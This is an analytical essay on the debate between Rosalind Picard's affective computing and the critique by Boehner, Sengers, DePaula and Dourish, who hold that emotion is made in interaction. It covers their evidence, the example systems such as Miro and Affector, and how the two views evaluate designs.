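# Phoebe Sengers' critique of affective computing: emotion as interaction, not information

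## Affective computing and the case for measuring emotion

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the research field that studies and designs how people use computers. It grew out of cognitive science, and *Cognitive and Cultural Views of Emotions* (DePaula and Dourish, 2005) traces HCI's founding assumption, that the mind can be understood and modelled in computational terms, to the same source. Affective computing is a neighbouring area that shares many of HCI's researchers. Rosalind Picard, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), coined the name in 1995 for computing that relates to, arises from or deliberately influences emotion. Much of the work since has gone into machines that recognise what a person feels from the face, the voice, or bodily signals such as pulse and sweat.

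In 2005 the HCI researchers Kirsten Boehner and Phoebe Sengers, of Cornell University, and Rogério DePaula and Paul Dourish, of the University of California, Irvine, objected to the picture of emotion behind that work. They argued that affective computing treats emotion as information, a definite internal state that a machine can detect, label and transmit, whereas people make emotion between them as they express and interpret it. *Affect* (Boehner, DePaula and colleagues, 2005) presented this argument at the Critical Computing conference in Aarhus, Denmark. *How emotion is made and measured* (Boehner, DePaula and colleagues, 2007), published in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*, extended it to evaluation.

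Sengers came to the subject through critical technical practice, the AI researcher Philip Agre's term for building systems while questioning the assumptions built into them. AI researchers adopted Agre's programs but not his criticism. Khovanskaya, Baumer and Sengers recount in *Double Binds and Double Blinds* that Sengers and others brought the method into HCI. Sengers used it there to build a system for conveying emotion that contains no model of emotion.

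Picard's side of the dispute is stronger than a summary of the objection makes it sound, and it starts with an argument about reason.

### Emotion and reasoning

Picard (2010) recounts in *Affective Computing* that she came to emotion through computer vision. In the early 1990s she was trying to work out how a machine could tell which part of a scene matters to a person, a problem that better edge detectors would not solve. Her reading about attention and memory kept leading her to brain structures that also handle emotion. She was reluctant to pursue the subject because she was a woman in engineering coming up for tenure and did not want to be associated with the word "emotional". A journal rejected her first essay on the subject, and one reviewer thought it would suit an in-flight magazine.

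Picard's essay *Affective Computing* circulated as an MIT technical report in 1995. (She gave the same main title to the book that followed and to two later articles.) The essay drew on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's studies of patients with frontal lobe damage. These patients had a reduced ability to feel, and they also made bad decisions. They took far too long over choices that other people make easily.

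Damasio's explanation is that emotion biases decisions. Picard, who called belief in "pure reason" "a logical howler", combined this with a point about logic. An infinite number of conclusions follow from any set of premises, and logic does not determine which are worth drawing, so something has to cut the search short. If emotion does this by biasing a person towards some options before they have fully compared them, a person without that bias may go on comparing indefinitely.

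Two years later Picard (1997), in *Affective Computing*, the book that launched the field, added evidence from perception. In experiments where people write down the words they hear, happy people are more likely to write "presents" than "presence", and sad people are more likely to write "banned" than "band". In a disclaimer relevant to later criticism, Picard also wrote that nobody knows what emotions are or what causes them, and that she would address these questions only as far as she needed to build the machines.

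All of this evidence is about people, so applying it to computers requires a further premise. One argument is that machines themselves need something like emotion to decide well. Picard took this seriously but did not make the field depend on it. Picard (2003), in *Affective computing*, granted that machines might reach the same goals by other means, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. The other argument concerns users' emotions and does not require machines to have any. If emotion affects what users notice, what they decide and when they give up, then software that ignores it lacks information about whether it is helping them.

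Picard's recurring example is a computer piano teacher. If it detects only the notes, it cannot tell a contented pupil from one who is about to quit. A pupil who makes many errors and is frustrated needs a slower pace and some encouragement. If the pupil plays the right notes but looks distressed, the cause could be a sad piece of music or a stuck key, and the program should ask.

In 2003 Sengers gave a real example, Microsoft's animated paperclip, which put on joyful expressions just after annoying people, sometimes while they were looking for how to turn it off. She cited a survey in which three-quarters of computer users admitted to swearing at their machines. Research at Stanford by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass had suggested that people treat computers socially even though they know better, which would explain why the paperclip seemed stupid as well as useless.

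### Why asking is not enough

Picard never ruled out the obvious method of asking users what they feel. Her 2000 survey of her group's work in the *IBM Systems Journal* described both self-report, a person's own account of what they feel, and what she called concurrent expression, signs of feeling that sensors pick up while the person does something else. Self-report gives people full control over the message and can bring out the causes of a feeling. Her group built several devices for it. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to the laboratory coffee machine and logged each tap along with which of 31 operating states the machine was in.

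Picard objected to relying on self-report alone. In an old classroom experiment, students had buttons for sending anonymous feedback. The buttons worked when someone asked a question and everyone pressed yes or no. They failed as a way to signal confusion, because students who were trying to understand something forgot to press them. Furrowing the brow takes no such effort, and it happens at the moment of difficulty, so one can match it to the sentence that caused it. Picard's group therefore made glasses that sensed the brow muscles, and she thought it good that a wearer could still keep a poker face. She also acknowledged that nonverbal signs are ambiguous and that people may dislike a machine that picks up things they did not know they had expressed.

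In the workshop paper *Evaluating affective interactions: Alternatives to asking what users feel*, Picard and Daily (2005) made a sharper case for measuring emotion. Boehner and colleagues list the paper's reasons for distrusting self-report: people may forget how they felt, misrepresent it to look better or please the researcher, or be unable to put it into words. Those who can describe their feelings often choose such moderate words that their answers hardly vary, which limits statistical analysis. Picard and Daily recommended measuring behaviour through bodily movement, physiological signals and task performance.

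These are real defects, and anyone who has filled in a satisfaction form will recognise a few of them. How much they justify is another matter, and a story Picard told in 2010 cuts both ways. Jodie, a young autistic woman, was pacing before a delayed talk when a friend told her that pacing was not helping. She thought it was, but was not certain, and stopped. A wristband showed that her skin conductance, which rises with the activity of the sympathetic nervous system, had gone down while she paced and up during the repetitive movements she made afterwards. On seeing the graph the friend said he would not tell her to stop again. Objective information about emotion, Picard concluded, "carries much more power than self-reported subjective feelings". But the graph agreed with what Jodie had already said. What it had more of was power over the friend, who had not listened to her. (Picard also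 disclosed that she had co-founded Affectiva, the company that made the sensor.)

### Eight emotions, one person

The case for measuring emotion depends largely on bodily signals carrying information about particular emotions. But after Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer's work in 1962, many psychologists believed that physiology shows only how aroused a person is. Picard and her students Elias Vyzas and Jennifer Healey tested this view in an experiment that she summarised in 2003.

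They began by studying one person over many weeks, whereas most studies put many people through a single short session and average the results. Picard wanted to remove the differences between people and see how ordinary daily variation affected the signals. Every day the subject sat nearly still and deliberately tried to feel and express each of eight states, which Healey (2000), in *Wearable and Automotive Systems for Affect Recognition from Physiology*, lists as no emotion, anger, hate, grief, platonic love, romantic love, joy and reverence.

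The researchers attached four sensors to the surface of the body in the same way each day to record jaw muscle tension, skin conductance, blood volume pulse (which also gives heart rate) and breathing. They then reduced each episode to a set of numbers, or features, such as a signal's average level, its variance and how fast it changed. Each episode thus became a point in a space with one dimension per feature.

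The remaining task was to find out whether points for the same emotion lay together. The most successful method first searched through subsets of the features and kept those that helped to tell the emotions apart. It then used a Fisher projection to look for combinations of those features that grouped episodes of the same emotion together and spread different emotions apart. Two emotions that overlap on every single measurement may still separate cleanly when the measurements are combined.

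In an early report, *Affective Pattern Classification* (1998), Vyzas and Picard correctly classified a little under half of the episodes in the full set, 3.9 times the rate of random guessing. Additional features raised the figure to 81%, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among eight categories. In *Toward Machine Emotional Intelligence* (2001), Picard, Vyzas and Healey reported the 81% as the highest rate so far for recognising emotion from physiology.

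A rough calculation suggests that this result is better than at least a crude version of the arousal-only view would predict. Healey sorted the eight states into four of high arousal and four of low. A system that could perfectly tell high from low, and nothing else, would have to guess among four states each time and would be right 25% of the time. A system at 81% is using something more, though finer gradations of arousal could account for part of it. Healey's own analysis is a reason for caution. With her original features, arousal was easier to detect than whether an emotion was positive or negative. Anger was clearly separate from the peaceful states, but positive and negative emotions overlapped.

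Picard was more cautious about the result than many people who have cited it. In 2003 she wrote that it would be wrong to conclude that a computer can recognise people's emotions with 80% accuracy. The algorithm had to choose one of eight labels and had no option for a different emotion or a mixture of two. She compared it to early speech recognition, when a computer picked which of eight digits a speaker had said. In 2000 she had already noted that the system was based on data from only one person, and that differences of age, culture and situation had yet to be studied.

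The features of different emotions on the same day also tended to cluster more tightly than the features of one emotion on different days, so Tuesday's anger could look more like Tuesday's joy than like Wednesday's anger. The team devised features and algorithms to correct for this, and the 81% result includes that correction. The need for it means that the raw data contained no fixed bodily signature of anger, even for one cooperative person sitting still.

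It also matters that the subject was deliberately trying to produce each emotion, because researchers used the intended emotion as the ground truth, the label treated as correct when training or testing a system. Daily life has no schedule of assigned emotions to supply these labels. When Healey put wearable sensors on people who walked, jogged and talked, physical motion often swamped the emotional signals. In one day's record, the episodes of emotion were sparse, and the wearer had not recognised them.

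### Weather, frustration and partial answers

Picard's 2003 article answers a series of criticisms that Eva Hudlicka, another researcher in the field, had written as devil's advocate. It came out two years before the first paper by Boehner and her co-authors, so it is not a reply to them. One of Hudlicka's criticisms was that people express emotion in such idiosyncratic ways that recognizing it accurately is close to hopeless. Picard's answer shows that she was far from thinking of emotions as a set of separate, labelled categories.

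She borrowed a comparison between emotion and weather from the psychologist Jerome Kagan. "Weather" is a word for the changing relations among wind, humidity, temperature and pressure. Occasionally these combine into something distinct enough to name, such as a storm or a blizzard, but most of the time they don't, and people say "partly cloudy" or "ok day". On this view, "emotion" is likewise a word for relations among outside incentives, thoughts and inner feelings, which occasionally combine into distinct states such as fear, joy and anger.

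Picard drew a prediction from the comparison between emotion and weather. She predicted that machines would come to recognise the emotional equivalents of a tornado at least as well as people can label them. She expected no such success for the states in between, since a machine cannot match human labels where humans have none. Picard thus gave up the idea that every moment of feeling has a correct name, but she still assumed that there is an emotional state for instruments to measure, whatever anyone calls it. Her critics would challenge that assumption.

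By 2003 Picard's group had largely stopped trying to tell joy from anger. It was instead trying to distinguish "the state you are in when all is going well with the computer" from the state you are in when it keeps getting in your way. This avoided the need to name particular emotions, since either state could be a mixture of several as long as its pattern of expression was distinctive. In *Frustrating the User On Purpose*, Scheirer, Fernandez and colleagues induced frustration in computer users, recorded physiological signals, video and behaviour, and developed a way to link the recordings to events. Healey did similar work with drivers. Over more than 36 hours on the road, her algorithms recognised levels of stress with 96% accuracy when she defined stress by the driving conditions, and 89% when she defined it from questionnaires.

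The retreat was arguably sensible, because the new target was easier to check and more useful to a designer.

A log of crashes and delays shows when a program went wrong, without anyone having to decide whether the user felt anger or despair. Picard wanted frustration added to the curves that compare computers on price and performance, so that a buyer could pick the less frustrating of two otherwise equal machines.

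Her defence of partial recognition is similarly practical. Infants respond to the emotion in a voice long before they understand the words, and dogs seem to notice when their owners have had a bad day, presumably without a sophisticated theory of affect. Imperfect recognition can still be useful, just as a weather forecast that does significantly better than chance keeps some people from getting wet. Where sensing falls short, a computer that can converse could ask how things are going.

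Picard's evidence for this last point was a doctoral project by Tim Bickmore, who built a conversational character to support people through a month-long exercise programme. One version asked about users' feelings and responded with concern, while a control version talked only about the task. Although users doubted that the character had feelings, and it told them its abilities were limited, they rated the caring version significantly higher on trust, respect and willingness to continue, on both day 7 and day 27. Picard credits the character's habit of asking people how they felt, so the result is good evidence for responding to emotion but much weaker evidence for sensing it.

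## The argument that emotion is made between people

Boehner and colleagues accept that skin sensors detect something. They ask how people came to see emotion as something a sensor could detect, and begin their answer with the physiology laboratories of the late nineteenth century.

### How emotion became a number

The critique draws its history from Otniel Dror, a historian of medicine. In *Counting the Affects*, Dror (2001) described the problem that emotion's reputation posed for scientists who wanted to study it. People of the time thought of emotion as feminine, spiritual and out of control, and of the laboratory as masculine, physical and tightly controlled. Scientists who brought fear or rage into the laboratory therefore risked letting in what it was supposed to keep out.

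Physiologists could not exclude emotion from their work, though. Dror argues in *The affect of experiment* that British and American physiologists found their animals' emotions were influencing their experiments, so they began to record, report and control those emotions.

Measurement also solved the problem of reputation, because an instrument attached to the body turned an emotion into a number or a curve. An experimenter could provoke fear and compare the result with a colleague's without anyone in the room seeming emotional. Experimenters preferred subjects who could produce clear emotions on demand, as an actor would. In *Techniques of the brain and the paradox of emotions, 1880-1930*, Dror adds that physiologists later used the brain to produce emotion, and that their study of "emotion" came to exclude the person or animal having the experience.

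Boehner and colleagues conclude that emotion entered science as a measurable biological fact because nineteenth-century scientists "could not imagine studying it scientifically any other way". They concede that all science belongs to some culture and still produces useful knowledge. But they object that, to make emotion fit, the scientists dropped whatever was personal, idiosyncratic or varied between cultures or periods. They see the same unease in the preface to Picard's 1997 book, where she admits to "a pride that shuns the 'touchy-feely'".

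Dror's own emphasis is different. He argues that numbers gave emotions another way to circulate in a culture that prized restraint, and allowed experimenters to produce feelings that were otherwise forbidden in a laboratory. On that reading, the graph was a way of expressing emotion to other people, which makes it a little awkward to separate measurement from interaction. Jodie's wristband graph was both a measurement and part of an interaction, since it persuaded her friend to let her pace.

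### Between eye and hand

Researchers who took up emotion in the 1990s and 2000s usually presented this as a break with the older picture of the user as a calculating machine. DePaula and Dourish tested that claim by comparing two diagrams, and the 2007 paper repeats the comparison. One, from the 1983 textbook *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction* by Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell, shows their "Model Human Processor", a schematic person who takes in information through the senses, processes it and acts on the result. The other is the three-level model of emotion from *Emotional Design* (2004) by Donald Norman, an influential writer on design. Norman's model adds emotion, but in both diagrams everything still happens inside the outline of a body, "caught between eye and hand".

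Affective computing challenges the idea that reason works alone, but it keeps the information-processing model of the mind and treats emotion as another input. DePaula and Dourish contrast this with an earlier turn in HCI towards social life, associated with the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. Researchers in that movement tried to dismantle the cognitive model instead of building on it.

Two diagrams are weak evidence for a claim about a whole field. Anyone who draws a mind will probably draw it inside a body, just as a wiring diagram of a telephone leaves out the person at the other end of the line. The comparison illustrates a habit of thought, but showing that the habit is a mistake requires a further argument.

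DePaula and Dourish draw that argument from the sociology of reason. Alfred Schutz wrote in 1943 that social scientists who explain conduct as formally weighing costs and benefits are projecting their own kind of reasoning onto other people. In daily life, people mostly rely on rough assumptions about how things usually go. Schutz described the ideal of everyday knowledge as "not certainty, nor even probability in a mathematical sense, but just likelihood", and people learn what is likely from the society they live in. Harold Garfinkel then studied jurors and found that they demonstrated rationality to one another to show that their positions were appropriate. DePaula and Dourish infer that if rationality is an outcome of social life, irrationality must be one too. Since Western thought ties emotion to the irrational, emotion would also have a social origin.

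The last step is doubtful because it treats a claim about a word as a claim about the thing the word stands for. The contrast between cold reason and hot emotion may well be a social product, but it doesn't follow that the fear felt by someone on a slipping ladder is one too. The anthropological evidence is better support for the view that emotion is made between people.

### Justifiable anger

Boehner and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form of the argument that emotion is cultural. In the weak form, emotions have different meanings, and meet with different degrees of approval, in different places. Boehner and colleagues criticise this form because it treats each culture as a self-contained unit with a list of properties and assumes the informational account of emotion. An engineer could satisfy it by adding a country setting to an emotion recogniser. They defend the strong form,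 in which culture helps to produce emotions.

Their main example comes from the anthropologist Catherine Lutz, who studied everyday life on Ifaluk, an atoll in Micronesia. People there speak of *song*, which Lutz translates as "justifiable anger". Someone may provoke it by taking more than a fair share at a communal meal, shirking group work, failing to show respect to an elder or breaking the dignified silence of daily life. Adults warn boisterous children that they will make others *song*. People also explain their actions by saying that they want to avoid provoking it. Westerners see anger as largely antisocial, but *song* holds people together because everyone tries to avoid causing it by behaving properly.

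A person has to understand their culture's rule about sharing food before breaking it can provoke *song*. Each time someone feels *song*, or warns a child about it, the rule gets stronger.

DePaula and Dourish agree that the Ifaluk draw the boundaries between emotions in different places, but they think that calling "anger" a poor translation misses Lutz's point. She separates bodily feeling from emotion, by which she means the cultural meanings that both inspire the feeling and give a person a way to interpret it. DePaula and Dourish argue that even classing a sensation as an emotion rather than a stomach-ache is a cultural matter.

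Their other cases show emotion shaping social relationships. Among the Ilongot of the northern Philippines, whom Michelle Rosaldo studied, shame helps determine who is equal to whom, and part of being an individual is refusing to let others shame you.

Boehner and colleagues also use the sociologist Jack Katz's work on angry drivers in Los Angeles, which guards against the impression faraway examples may give that emotions are cultural for islanders but natural for Californians. They are interested in how drivers bring existing ideas about age, race and gender to their reading of what another driver has just done, and act those ideas out as they get angry. They do not claim that this anger is peculiar to Los Angeles. A car changing lanes is a physical event, but taking it as an insult requires some view of who is driving and what they meant by it. Boehner and colleagues write that identifying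 such a state as anger, and not as frustration or disappointment, is "every bit as culturally determined as song".

They build their positive account from these cases. People often begin with vague and confusing sensations, then work out what they feel by expressing it and seeing how others react. Over time the feeling takes on a definite meaning. Someone who snaps "I'm fine" and then sees a friend's face may discover at that moment that they are not fine. In an image borrowed from Garfinkel, trying to get past this process to the real emotion underneath is like complaining that the walls of a building block the view of what is holding up the roof.

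### A choice of models

Boehner and colleagues say that they do not dismiss the bodily side of emotion, though their strong claim can sound as if it does. They want to understand how people come to recognise bodily events as emotional, and what follows socially when they do. In their account, people also reshape their culture as they act in it, so culture does not fully control them.

They are equally restrained about their opponents. They present a choice between two models, "not a refutation of affect as information by affect as interaction", and hold that neither model can be called more correct in advance. They allow that laboratory scientists may do better with a model that yields reproducible hypotheses, but suggest that designers should choose by the consequences, asking who gets to decide what a person feels, which experiences a system leaves out, and whether it enriches or flattens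 emotional life.

This modest conclusion is hard to reconcile with the paper's earlier claim that neither *song* nor anger is "primary, natural, or inherent". If that claim is true, an account of anger as a natural internal state is wrong, and calling it an alternative lens is just polite. If neither model is more correct, the paper has not established the earlier claim.

The two models could be reconciled if one describes events in the body and the other describes the named and recognised episodes that people care about. Lutz's distinction between feeling and emotion leaves room for this. But Picard could then keep using bodily signals, and much of the disagreement would be about whether an engineer who has measured events in the body can claim to have found one of those episodes.

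### History, causes and sunburn

A concept can have a cultural history and still name an internal state. Dror explains how scientists came to think of emotion as measurable, but they could have been right even if their reasons were bad. People built thermometers before they had a settled theory of temperature, and the instruments helped shape the concept, but that does not mean heat arises between people.

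The history can, however, weaken the evidence from laboratory experiments. If experimenters accepted only the emotions that registered on their instruments, and favoured subjects who could produce them on cue, then their tidy results are a poor guide to emotion elsewhere. Boehner and colleagues make this point, writing that the clarity of the emotions a method finds comes from the method. It applies to Picard's eight-emotion experiment, whose subject produced each state deliberately.

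They go too far when they add that both approaches look for a particular kind of emotion and "both succeed in finding it". Picard's experiment could have failed. If the signals had not differed systematically across the eight states, her classifier would have scored close to chance, however firmly she believed in emotion as information.

*Song* is a harder case because "culture produces emotion" is ambiguous. It can mean that culture is one of the causes of emotion, in that the rules about sharing food determine what provokes an islander. A defender of the informational account can easily accept this, since things outside a person often cause states inside them.

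It can also mean that without the rules the state would not be *song* at all. Even this implies less than it seems to. The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that a patch of red skin is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, so another patch could match it exactly and not be a sunburn. The burn is still on the skin, but nobody could identify it as a sunburn by examining the skin alone.

If *song* is like that, there is a state inside the islander, and an instrument may register some of it. But no wristband could identify it as *song*, because whether the anger is justifiable or mere bad temper depends on whether somebody really did take too much food. An engineer could add a camera and a list of rules, but the machine would then have to judge whether the share was unfair, which the people at the meal may be arguing about. This conclusion is narrower than the claim that people make emotion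 between them, but it is better supported, and it is already a problem for a system that reads only the body.

### Whether the critique describes Picard

Some of the criticisms describe affective computing in general more accurately than they describe Picard, its founder. The 2007 paper's abstract describes a view of emotions as discrete units that people and computers can transmit "in a loss-free manner". But Boehner and colleagues themselves report that Picard wrote in her 1997 book that people can never know exactly how someone else is feeling and must always infer it. Picard made a similar concession in her 2003 weather comparison, which the 2007 paper does not cite.

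The critics' approach also overlaps with work by Picard's collaborators. Carson Reynolds, who published with Picard, helped design EmoteMail, one of the systems that the critics present as close to their own view.

The critics can still fairly reply that Picard, in saying a feeling can only be inferred, assumes there is a fact about it to infer. Her caveats are about how well anyone can know an emotional state, while the critique is about whether a finished state exists before people start to express and interpret it. So the critics are right about her deepest assumption, but the words "discrete" and "loss-free" are unfair to her.

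Their method probably contributed to this. The HCI researcher Jeffrey Bardzell, who makes a partly similar criticism of cognitive approaches to aesthetics, observes in Interaction Culture's *An Aesthetic Confrontation* (2012) that they survey a range of literature and draw a critical synthesis from it, whereas he prefers to quote one author at length and look for contradictions. A synthesis can identify a tendency that no single author spells out, and the four do hedge with words like "often". But any one author can fairly object that the synthesis misrepresents their work. Bardzell mentions that Picard criticised the critique in a commentary on an encyclopedia chapter about affective computing by the Swedish HCI researcher Kristina Höök.

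### Affect before emotion

Other readers thought the four authors had not taken the argument far enough. In *Exploring affect in interaction design, interaction-based art and digital art*, an editorial for the *Fibreculture Journal*, Fritsch and Markussen credit them with an alternative to the informational model but complain that the relation between the affective and the emotional "remains relatively unexplained". The complaint is fair, since the 2005 paper has "affect" in its title, the 2007 paper has "emotion", and the authors use the two words without distinguishing them.

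The distinction between affect and emotion is important in affect theory, a tradition in philosophy and cultural studies that draws on Spinoza and the contemporary theorist Brian Massumi. Fritsch (2017), in *Affective Interaction Design at the End of the World*, defines affect as an intensity that acts on the body directly and raises or lowers its capacity to act. Affect is "pre-personal", meaning it comes before anyone experiences it as their own. Emotion is affect that a person has consciously recognised. In his example, someone who gets angry feels something before recognising it as anger.

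Fritsch also thinks the interactional approach may treat affect too narrowly. Its designers often build systems that prompt people to reflect on their own emotional situation, which can reduce affect to an individual's immediate feeling, even though the theory was meant to locate emotion outside the individual. Fritsch wants designers to consider the role of affect in financial markets, social media and activist politics, and to work on problems such as the climate crisis, where fear and uncertainty make it hard to act.

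Boehner and colleagues offer the beginnings of an answer when they mention vague sensations that take on meaning over time. But they never say what those sensations are, and this is where they disagree most sharply with Picard. If something happens in the body before anyone calls it anger, a sensor might detect it. Fritsch would object, because he holds that affect lies between a person and a system and is a property of neither. But he also cites Munezero and colleagues, who used Massumi's ideas to distinguish affect, feeling, emotion, sentiment and opinion so that they could be detected in text. Evidently, affect theory can be used to build classifiers too. Theorists also disagree about whether any affective process runs independently of thought and intention, as separating affect from emotion seems to require.

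In August 2025, twenty years after the first paper, the Aarhus conference returned to the subject. *Sticking with Affect in HCI and Design* (2025) builds on the move from information to interaction and proposes a further move from interaction to relation. Lone Bertelsen's essay in the *Fibreculture* issue helps explain this change of word. As Fritsch and Markussen summarise her, interactivity presupposes individuals who exist before they meet, whereas she is interested in what happens before anyone can distinguish one individual from another. The 2025 paper uses three examples to extend the account beyond human beings, to care across ecologies and to affect in times of crisis. It also follows how affective encounters change over time.

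This extends the theory well beyond Lutz's evidence. *Song* depends on people who share rules, can tell when someone has broken them and can warn a child about the result. A rising sea can frighten the people of an atoll, but it cannot take part in that kind of exchange. A relational account that includes the sea will need a different kind of evidence from the fieldwork that made the strong cultural claim persuasive.

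## How the two views build and judge systems

In their 2007 paper, Boehner and colleagues compare pairs of systems with similar aims to show how the two accounts of emotion differ in practice. An informational system succeeds if the emotion it outputs matches the one that was put in, while an interactional system succeeds if people find it useful for working out what they or others feel.

### A cartoon or a photograph

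Instant messaging carries little besides text, and El Kaliouby and Robinson (2004) tried to add facial expressions with FAIM (Facial Affect in Instant Messaging). The program films people as they type and uses cues such as mouth shape and head movements to assign each person to one of seven states: happy, surprised, agreeing, disagreeing, confused, indecisive or neutral. The recipient sees a cartoon character expressing that state alongside the message.

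EmoteMail also uses a camera. It photographs people while they write an email, turns each photograph into a stark black-and-white image and puts it beside the paragraph they were typing. The colour of a paragraph shows how long it took to write. The system does not classify anything, so the recipient has to interpret the images and colours, and may know that this sender always scowls when concentrating.

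If FAIM mistakes concentration for confusion, the recipient sees a confused cartoon and can't check it against the sender's face. EmoteMail instead passes on the evidence, which can be ambiguous. A paragraph that took ten minutes may have been painful to write, or a phone call may have interrupted the writer.

Boehner and colleagues prefer the second design, but their comparison leaves out a disadvantage for the sender. A cartoon hides the sender's face, which someone who has been crying might prefer. FAIM's short list of states is also less crude than it looks, since people routinely signal agreement, disagreement and confusion with a nod or a frown. The comparison covers design decisions and does not test whether recipients understood senders better with one system than the other.

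Another of their examples, eMoto, gives the sender more control. Users change the colours and patterns behind a text message by gesturing with a stylus, varying the pressure and movement to suit the feeling. The Swedish group designed it for an "affective loop", in which the system's reactions reinforce the emotion the user expresses, so people may start by acting out a feeling they do not have and end up having it.

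### Miro's wrong answers

Two of the four authors had worked on a pair of office systems, and the paper's best evidence comes from their experience with the first, Miro. Miro projected an animated abstract painting onto a wall in a shared area of an office building. People who worked there filled in an online survey about whether they felt, for example, happy or sad, tired or wired, and the software combined their answers to adjust the painting. A yellower background meant a happier office, a bluer one meant a sadder office, and fast-moving dots meant high energy. The number and clustering of the dots also changed.

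A system can fit the informational account without using body sensors. Miro had none and relied entirely on self-report, but Boehner and colleagues count it as informational because its designers gave each colour and speed a meaning in advance and expected viewers to work out that meaning.

The team found that people could not easily read Miro's painting, and that it did not seem to capture the right emotional climate. But people often came across the painting in pairs or groups and discussed what it might mean. One person told another that it seemed to show a lot of stress because of the deadlines for National Science Foundation grants. This was a misreading by Miro's own rules, but it brought up the deadlines, which Miro could not have detected. Boehner and colleagues conclude that the painting helped the two towards a shared understanding of the mood in the office.

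The team deserves credit for reporting their own system's failure, but their interpretation of it is less well supported. If people misread the painting and benefited anyway, the survey may have contributed nothing, and a screen of dots moving at random might have started the same conversation. Running such a screen for a few weeks would have been a useful test. The survey may also have been right about the office and the person with the grant deadline wrong, in which case the two colleagues were moving towards a shared misunderstanding.

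### A window between two offices

The designers built Affector to encourage the kind of talk that Miro had started by accident. It was a video link between the adjoining private offices of two colleagues who were friends. Each saw a distorted view of the other's room. The two colleagues set the rules for the distortion themselves, linking things the system could detect, such as light, skin colour or movement, to effects such as inverted colours, coarse pixels or ghostly trails behind a moving person.

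Affector's software contained no rule linking a dark room to a bad mood. Its designers drew on the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that a machine can behave in ways that look intelligent without an elaborate internal model of the world. Similarly, Affector's output could look emotional to the two friends without the software representing any emotion. If the picture did not suit their reading of each other, the friends could change the rules.

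This put into practice an idea from an earlier workshop paper, *Experience as Interpretation*, by Sengers, Boehner and colleagues. They proposed involving users in sensing and inference, so that users would know which signs a system had picked up and how it had interpreted them. They contrasted this with a black box that detects signs and outputs an emotion.

In *Evaluating affector*, Sengers, Boehner and colleagues (2005) describe an unusual method they call autobiographical design, in which the same people designed, used and evaluated Affector. They argue that nobody can evaluate the system by itself, because its meaning depends on how people take it up and alter it. The team kept some objective records, such as the number of interactions, and used them to prompt users to tell stories about what had been going on.

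Boehner and colleagues report that the two users spent time working out together what the distortions meant, and that Affector works only for people who already have a relationship outside it. They write much more about the reasons for the design than about what the friends learned about each other from it, and they report no result as definite as Miro's failure.

### Two ways to study a game player

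The same disagreement affects how researchers judge products that aren't meant to convey emotion, such as video games. Boehner and colleagues compare two 2006 methods for finding out what players feel during a game.

Mandryk, Atkins and Inkpen used body sensors to establish a physiological profile for each of several states, including boredom, challenge, excitement, frustration and fun. They then recorded signals such as heart rate, skin conductance and muscle activity throughout a game and compared them with the profiles. A designer could use the result to find when players got bored, without interrupting them to ask.

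Isbister and colleagues gave players a set of hand-sized sculpted objects instead. Some had pointed edges and others bulbous curves, and none had a fixed meaning. Players picked them up and gestured with them during the game, then explained their choices to the researcher. Two people might use the same spiky object for different feelings, and someone could feel "pointy" without first deciding whether that was excitement or annoyance.

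In the first method, researchers usually hide the readings from the player because seeing them might change the signals, so the researcher makes the final decision about what they mean. The second relies on co-interpretation, in which researchers and users work out together what a feeling or a system's output meant. Sengers and colleagues credit the term to Gaver, Beaver and Benford, who used it for the way designer, system and user make meaning together. Co-interpretation can still involve sensors. For example, a researcher could show players their heart-rate graph and ask what was happening when it jumped.

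A studio deciding which level to cut can plot heart-rate curves from fifty players on one chart. Fifty conversations about spiky objects are harder to combine, but they can reveal that players hated a level for a reason nobody had thought to measure.

### Is the validation circular?

Boehner and colleagues' sharper objection to body measures is about where these measures get their authority. To establish that heart rate indicates whether a feeling is positive or negative, researchers show people pictures from a standard set, look for a consistent change, and then ask them what they felt. The measure counts as valid only if it matches the answers. Once it does, researchers use heart rate instead of the answers, and justify this by the defects of self-report that Picard and Daily listed. The method "erases its tracks" because researchers treat self-report as inferior after using it as the standard.

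The objection is weaker than it sounds, because scientists often calibrate an instrument against something less reliable. A light meter's brightness scale comes from experiments on how bright different lights look to people, but photographers sensibly trust the meter over their own eyes, which adapt to a dim room. Measuring emotion could work the same way. Most people can say whether a picture is pleasant just after seeing it, but an hour after a game they may not remember which minute bored them. A researcher can therefore calibrate heart rate against people's reports on the pictures and then use it to study the game without circular reasoning.

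The critics have a point about the calibration, because agreement between reports and heart rate cannot show which is the better measure of a feeling. Suppose that each tracks the feeling imperfectly and that their errors are unrelated. On the usual scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the correlation between the two measures will then be the product of their separate correlations with the feeling. The researcher will observe 0.63 whether reports score 0.9 and heart rate 0.7, or the other way around.

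Researchers therefore need further evidence to prefer heart rate, such as which players give up on the game. Not all work with body sensors is circular, because some of it has such evidence. Healey, for instance, defined drivers' stress by road conditions as well as by questionnaires.

To use the circularity as an argument against body measures, the critics would have to show that the calibration fails when the setting changes. They have reason to expect this, because signals linked to emotion also respond to other things people do, and someone may experience the same signal as emotional in one situation but not in another. How often the calibration fails has to be measured, and the poor performance of laboratory-tested frustration detectors on real callers is the right kind of evidence.

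The critics also claim that changes in how people describe a feeling are part of how the emotion develops and should not count as errors. But this claim is the interactional account itself, and the history of heart-rate validation does not establish it. If a player calls a level infuriating at the time and a great challenge the next day, someone who thinks of emotion as an internal state will say that the player has misremembered. The critics need a case where the later description is more useful than the earlier one, for example because it better predicts whether the player comes back.

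Their objection is strongest when an evaluator uses a sensor to overrule someone's account of their own feelings. If researchers validated a bodily pattern against self-report, it is labeled "frustrated" only because other people who showed it said they were frustrated. When a player shows the same pattern but denies being frustrated, the evaluator is trusting those people's reports over the player's own. That may be justified, but it is a stretch to call it an objective measurement.

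### How a co-interpreted system could fail

Interactional systems face the opposite difficulty. If Miro could succeed through a misreading, it is hard to see what would count as failure. Boehner and colleagues' criterion is whether the system helps people feel, think about and make sense of their emotions. They also suggest treating evaluation as one kind of critique among several. Critique can still be negative, just as a film critic can pan a film without measuring it.

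Unlike most film critics, however, Affector's evaluators were judging their own work. They had built the system and lived with it, which gave them strong reason to find it meaningful. One worry about self-report is that people try to please the researcher, and that worry largely remains when the participants are the researchers.

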